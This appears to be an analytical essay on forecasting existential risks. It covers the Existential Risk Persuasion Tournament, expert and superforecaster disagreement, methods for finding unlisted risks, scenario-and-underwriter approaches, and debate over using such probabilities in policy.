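People who forecast ordinary political and economic events can measure their accuracy. The Good Judgment Project asked more than 2,000 volunteers to forecast world events and scored their answers. Some, whom it called superforecasters, did consistently well and outperformed professional intelligence analysts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a 70 per cent forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09.

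In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to bring superforecasters together with experts. The 169 participants forecast dozens of risks and trends between June and October. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and could revise them. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of debate and revision. Finally, the merged teams saw what other teams had written and could revise once more.

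Because no one would survive to receive a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030, for predicting what other participants would say, and for persuading them. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table combines median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with those that Clancy reports for pandemics.

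| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Engineered disease kills over 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% |
| Natural disease kills over 1% of humanity | 8.14% | 3.62% |

In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters differed most about artificial intelligence and least about nuclear war. But even for extinction through nuclear war, the experts' median of 0.55 per cent was over seven times the superforecasters' 0.074 per cent. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so the estimates may partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, as well as knowledge of each hazard.

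Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, since nobody expected to face an embarrassing score on a distant question. In line with this, the people most worried about artificial intelligence made extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

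The way the tournament ran may also have contributed. About half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed mostly argued through written comments. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details were hard to remember. Another had wanted to talk to people directly. Long conversations might have changed more minds, but they could not have supplied evidence that neither side had.

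### Accuracy on nearer questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both underestimated progress in artificial intelligence, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which happened. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Machines were removing 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.6 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

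Individual participants' forecasts were much more accurate than the public's, but did not beat a formula that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's, but not clearly more accurate than continuing the trend.

Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no relationship to their long-term estimates, though the researchers had hoped it would show whose estimates to trust. The most accurate quarter did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the least accurate quarter, so the results so far favour neither the 6 per cent estimate nor the 1 per cent estimate.

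Skill on near questions may not carry over to distant ones. People who expect things to go on much as before do well on short-term questions, because over two years things usually do. Someone who forecast every year that civilisation would not collapse would be right until the year it did. Superforecasters also learn from frequent scores, but nobody has ever received a score for a forecast about the end of civilisation. Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters' success fell significantly on questions more than a year ahead. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already pointed out that feedback in this field is slow, and that it is hard to find nearer events that could stand in for the distant ones.

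Even waiting until 2100 would settle very little about which forecasts of extinction were right. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 1 per cent chance will have a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who gave it 6 per cent will have 0.0036, both excellent scores. Survival would be very weak evidence for the lower figure, because it is only 1.05 times as likely if that figure is right (99 per cent compared with 94).

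A different panel has recently come closer to agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters rated the likely effect of artificial intelligence on society by 2040 for a second time, nine months after the first. On a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Faster progress than many people expected may have brought the groups together. There is no comparable stream of evidence about supervolcanoes or worldwide famine. The exercise was also not a repeat of the tournament, and it asked about the size of AI's effects rather than about extinction.

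### Searching for risks that nobody has listed

Forecasters can only answer the questions they are asked, so a tournament does not reduce second-order uncertainty, which is ignorance of which risks exist. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to search for missing risks. For any possible catastrophe, researchers would ask which critical system fails, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Examples range from the cells of the body to the climate and the food supply.

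Suppose a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory. The first system to fail is the human body. If enough people fall ill or stay at home, hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries may also fail, and those failures could do more harm than the virus.

The virus spreads because it copies itself and because aircraft carry infected people between continents. Without aircraft, it might still spread worldwide, but health officials would have more time to respond.

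Several failures could let a pandemic start in a laboratory. A technician might make a mistake, the laboratory might have too few staff or reward speed over care, and there might be no international body with the power to inspect it. Each failure suggests a different remedy. Better training would help prevent the technician's mistake but would not make up for the lack of inspections. A pandemic that began because governments had neglected to monitor farm animals would spread and affect the body in much the same way, but would need other remedies.

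Researchers can then look for new risks by changing one answer and keeping the rest. If the victim is wheat instead of people, the scenario becomes a crop disease that spreads on the wind and in grain shipments. If the thing that copies itself is a computer program, it might shut down power stations and mines. Avin and colleagues sort critical systems into seven broad groups, means of spread into three, and failures of response into four levels, which gives 84 combinations before anyone considers the details. Many will be harmless or make no sense, but a researcher who goes through them all may notice one that nobody has studied.

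They acknowledge that even a complete search would not rule out surprises. Before 1974, a chart like this might have prompted someone to ask what could damage the ozone layer, but it could not have supplied the chemistry that identified spray cans as a possible cause. In Currie's terms, the chart makes speculation more likely to be productive, because each combination gives a specialist something specific to investigate.

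### Scenarios and underwriters

A detailed scenario can also help experts to think about an event they would otherwise dismiss. Beard and colleagues describe interviews in which the researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural illness that would kill a billion people. Many doubted that this could ever happen. Manheim asked whether there was any fundamental reason why not, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. After this exercise, only one still called it impossible, and that specialist gave a reason other people can examine, which was that public health services would always stop the disease in time.

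But a vivid scenario can also make an event seem more likely than it is, especially to the person who wrote it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having different people write the scenarios and judge them. (This Carpenter is a political scientist, not the ecologist who studied the lake.) One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who normally price risks, would then estimate the probability of each catastrophe and the damage it would do. Officials or company managers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process regularly. The method was proposed for risks from advanced AI but could apply to any danger without a historical record.

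It builds on an existing American practice. Under a government programme for terrorism insurance, insurers have had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions specify the street corner, the hour and the wind direction, so an insurer can look up which customers are in the path.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past events leave out everything that has not happened yet. Writing scenarios moves some catastrophes from the unimagined group to the imagined group, where underwriters can assess them.

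Adding a scenario could change an estimate greatly. In an invented example, the only kind of accident on record happens once in ten years and costs £1 billion, an average of £100 million a year. The scenario team then describes an accident that would cost £500 billion. If the underwriters think it likely to happen once in 1,000 years, it adds £500 million a year and makes the total six times as large. If they think it likely once in 100,000 years, it adds only £5 million a year.

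The result then depends on a probability that nobody can check. The Atlanta exercise avoids this problem because it covers only losses, and insurers know what buildings are worth and how many people work in them. Dark speculation would be much more reliable for estimating damage than likelihood. Keeping the teams separate prevents writers from judging their own stories, but it cannot make up for the underwriters' lack of data. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deep uncertainty would remain.

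### Who makes the estimates

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the people who produce these numbers are too alike. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from a few very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's most influential work combines three uncommon beliefs: that people should aim for the greatest total well-being, that technology should transform human beings into something better, and that the distant future matters overwhelmingly.

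Experts' beliefs about what makes a good future can affect what they count as an existential catastrophe, and therefore the probability they give when a survey asks about one. Under Bostrom's definition, a future in which people live well and fairly for a billion years without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never achieve what technology makes possible, though many people would call that future a success. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and newspapers repeatedly misreported this as the chance of extinction.

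The tournament provides some evidence that its experts came from a narrow pool. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. This might help explain the gap between the groups. But people may also join the movement because they have studied the dangers and found them serious, so the figures do not show which group is biased.

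Cremer and Kemp say that an unrepresentative group's view may still be true, but that relying on it alone is risky. They propose studying the causes and probability of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having. This seems right, and it would make surveys easier to interpret, since people with very different values can agree on whether extinction has occurred. Some bias would remain, because an expert's background also affects which scenarios come to mind.

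### Whether policy should use these probabilities

The first argument against using expert probabilities in policy is that they are unstable. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the size of the effect surprised the team, and suggested that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change a policy decision.

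Cremer and Kemp add that a guess looks scientific to the public when it is given as a number, and that such guesses become dangerous in expected value calculations, which multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. When the stakes are huge, these calculations can justify almost anything. In one thought experiment, a stranger promises the philosopher Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the promise is true, its expected value is a thousand happy days, and by this reasoning he should hand over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp think similar reasoning could lead governments to accept extreme measures, such as mass surveillance, to prevent very speculative dangers. They suggest that a danger should meet a minimum standard of plausibility before anyone acts on it.

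Defenders of numerical estimates reply that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a government could spend £1 billion on spare transformers that would prevent £200 billion of damage in an extreme solar storm. If it declines because it thinks the transformers are not worth the money, it is acting as if the chance of such a storm during their working life is below 1 in 200. Leaving that figure unstated makes the judgement harder to challenge.

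The reply is persuasive about choices of this kind, but the refusal implies only an upper limit on the likelihood, and it may have had nothing to do with solar storms if the money was needed for hospitals. Ministers may also disagree about how much damage they should be willing to risk. Even if every decision involves a judgement about likelihood, a survey of experts may not be a good source for it. However, a minimum standard of plausibility is itself a rough judgement of probability, so Cremer and Kemp cannot do without such judgements either. Their argument is stronger against precise figures and enormous stakes than against estimating likelihood at all.

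### One number, a range or a plan for several cases

Averaging forecasts gives a single number that is easy to use but can hide the disagreement that matters most. Clancy asked whether faster scientific progress would do more good than harm if it also made engineered pandemics possible sooner. From the tournament's forecasts, he calculated that the experts' annual risk of extinction from such pandemics was about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the answer depends on which group one believes. With the experts' figure, faster science is a bad idea for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than a hundred years of present well-being, while with the superforecasters' figure it is a bad idea only for those who value that future vastly more.

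A range of estimates shows the disagreement but may not settle whether to take a precaution. If the precaution is worth its cost only when the chance of disaster is above 2 per cent, a range of 1 to 6 per cent leaves the decision open. If it were cheap enough to be worthwhile at half a per cent, the whole range would justify it, and there would be no need to decide between the experts and the superforecasters.

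Ranges can also be too narrow. The margin of error around the tournament's medians shows how much they might change with another sample of similar people, not how far wrong the whole group might be. Beard and colleagues recommend the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of terms for likelihood and another for confidence in a finding. An expert could then put a risk at 1 per cent and add that the evidence for that estimate is very weak.

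The remaining option is to look for a plan that works in many scenarios. Avin and colleagues point out that a large asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests. Ways of producing food without sunlight would help after any of them, whereas an asteroid deflection system would help with only one.

Suppose that the three disasters would do equal harm, that deflection would prevent 90 per cent of the harm from an asteroid, and that the food plan would prevent 40 per cent of the harm from any of the three. If the plans cost the same, deflection is better only if 0.9*a* is greater than 0.4(*a* + *v* + *n*), where *a*, *v* and *n* are the chances of an asteroid, an eruption and a war. An asteroid must therefore be more than 80 per cent as likely as an eruption and a war combined. Very large eruptions happen about once in 17,000 years, and asteroids at least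 five kilometres across hit about once in six million years, so on these assumptions the food plan is better, even without an estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

A plan of this kind still depends on probability, but a rough comparison can be enough where an exact figure would be impossible to get. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that a measure relevant to several risks is not automatically the best, because cost and the chance of success also matter. The choice of scenarios matters too. Food production without sunlight would do little against a pandemic, and if it relied on factories, it might fail in a war that also destroyed the power grid. Planners who considered only the dimmed sun would miss this weakness, so they should also test the plan against a long power cut.
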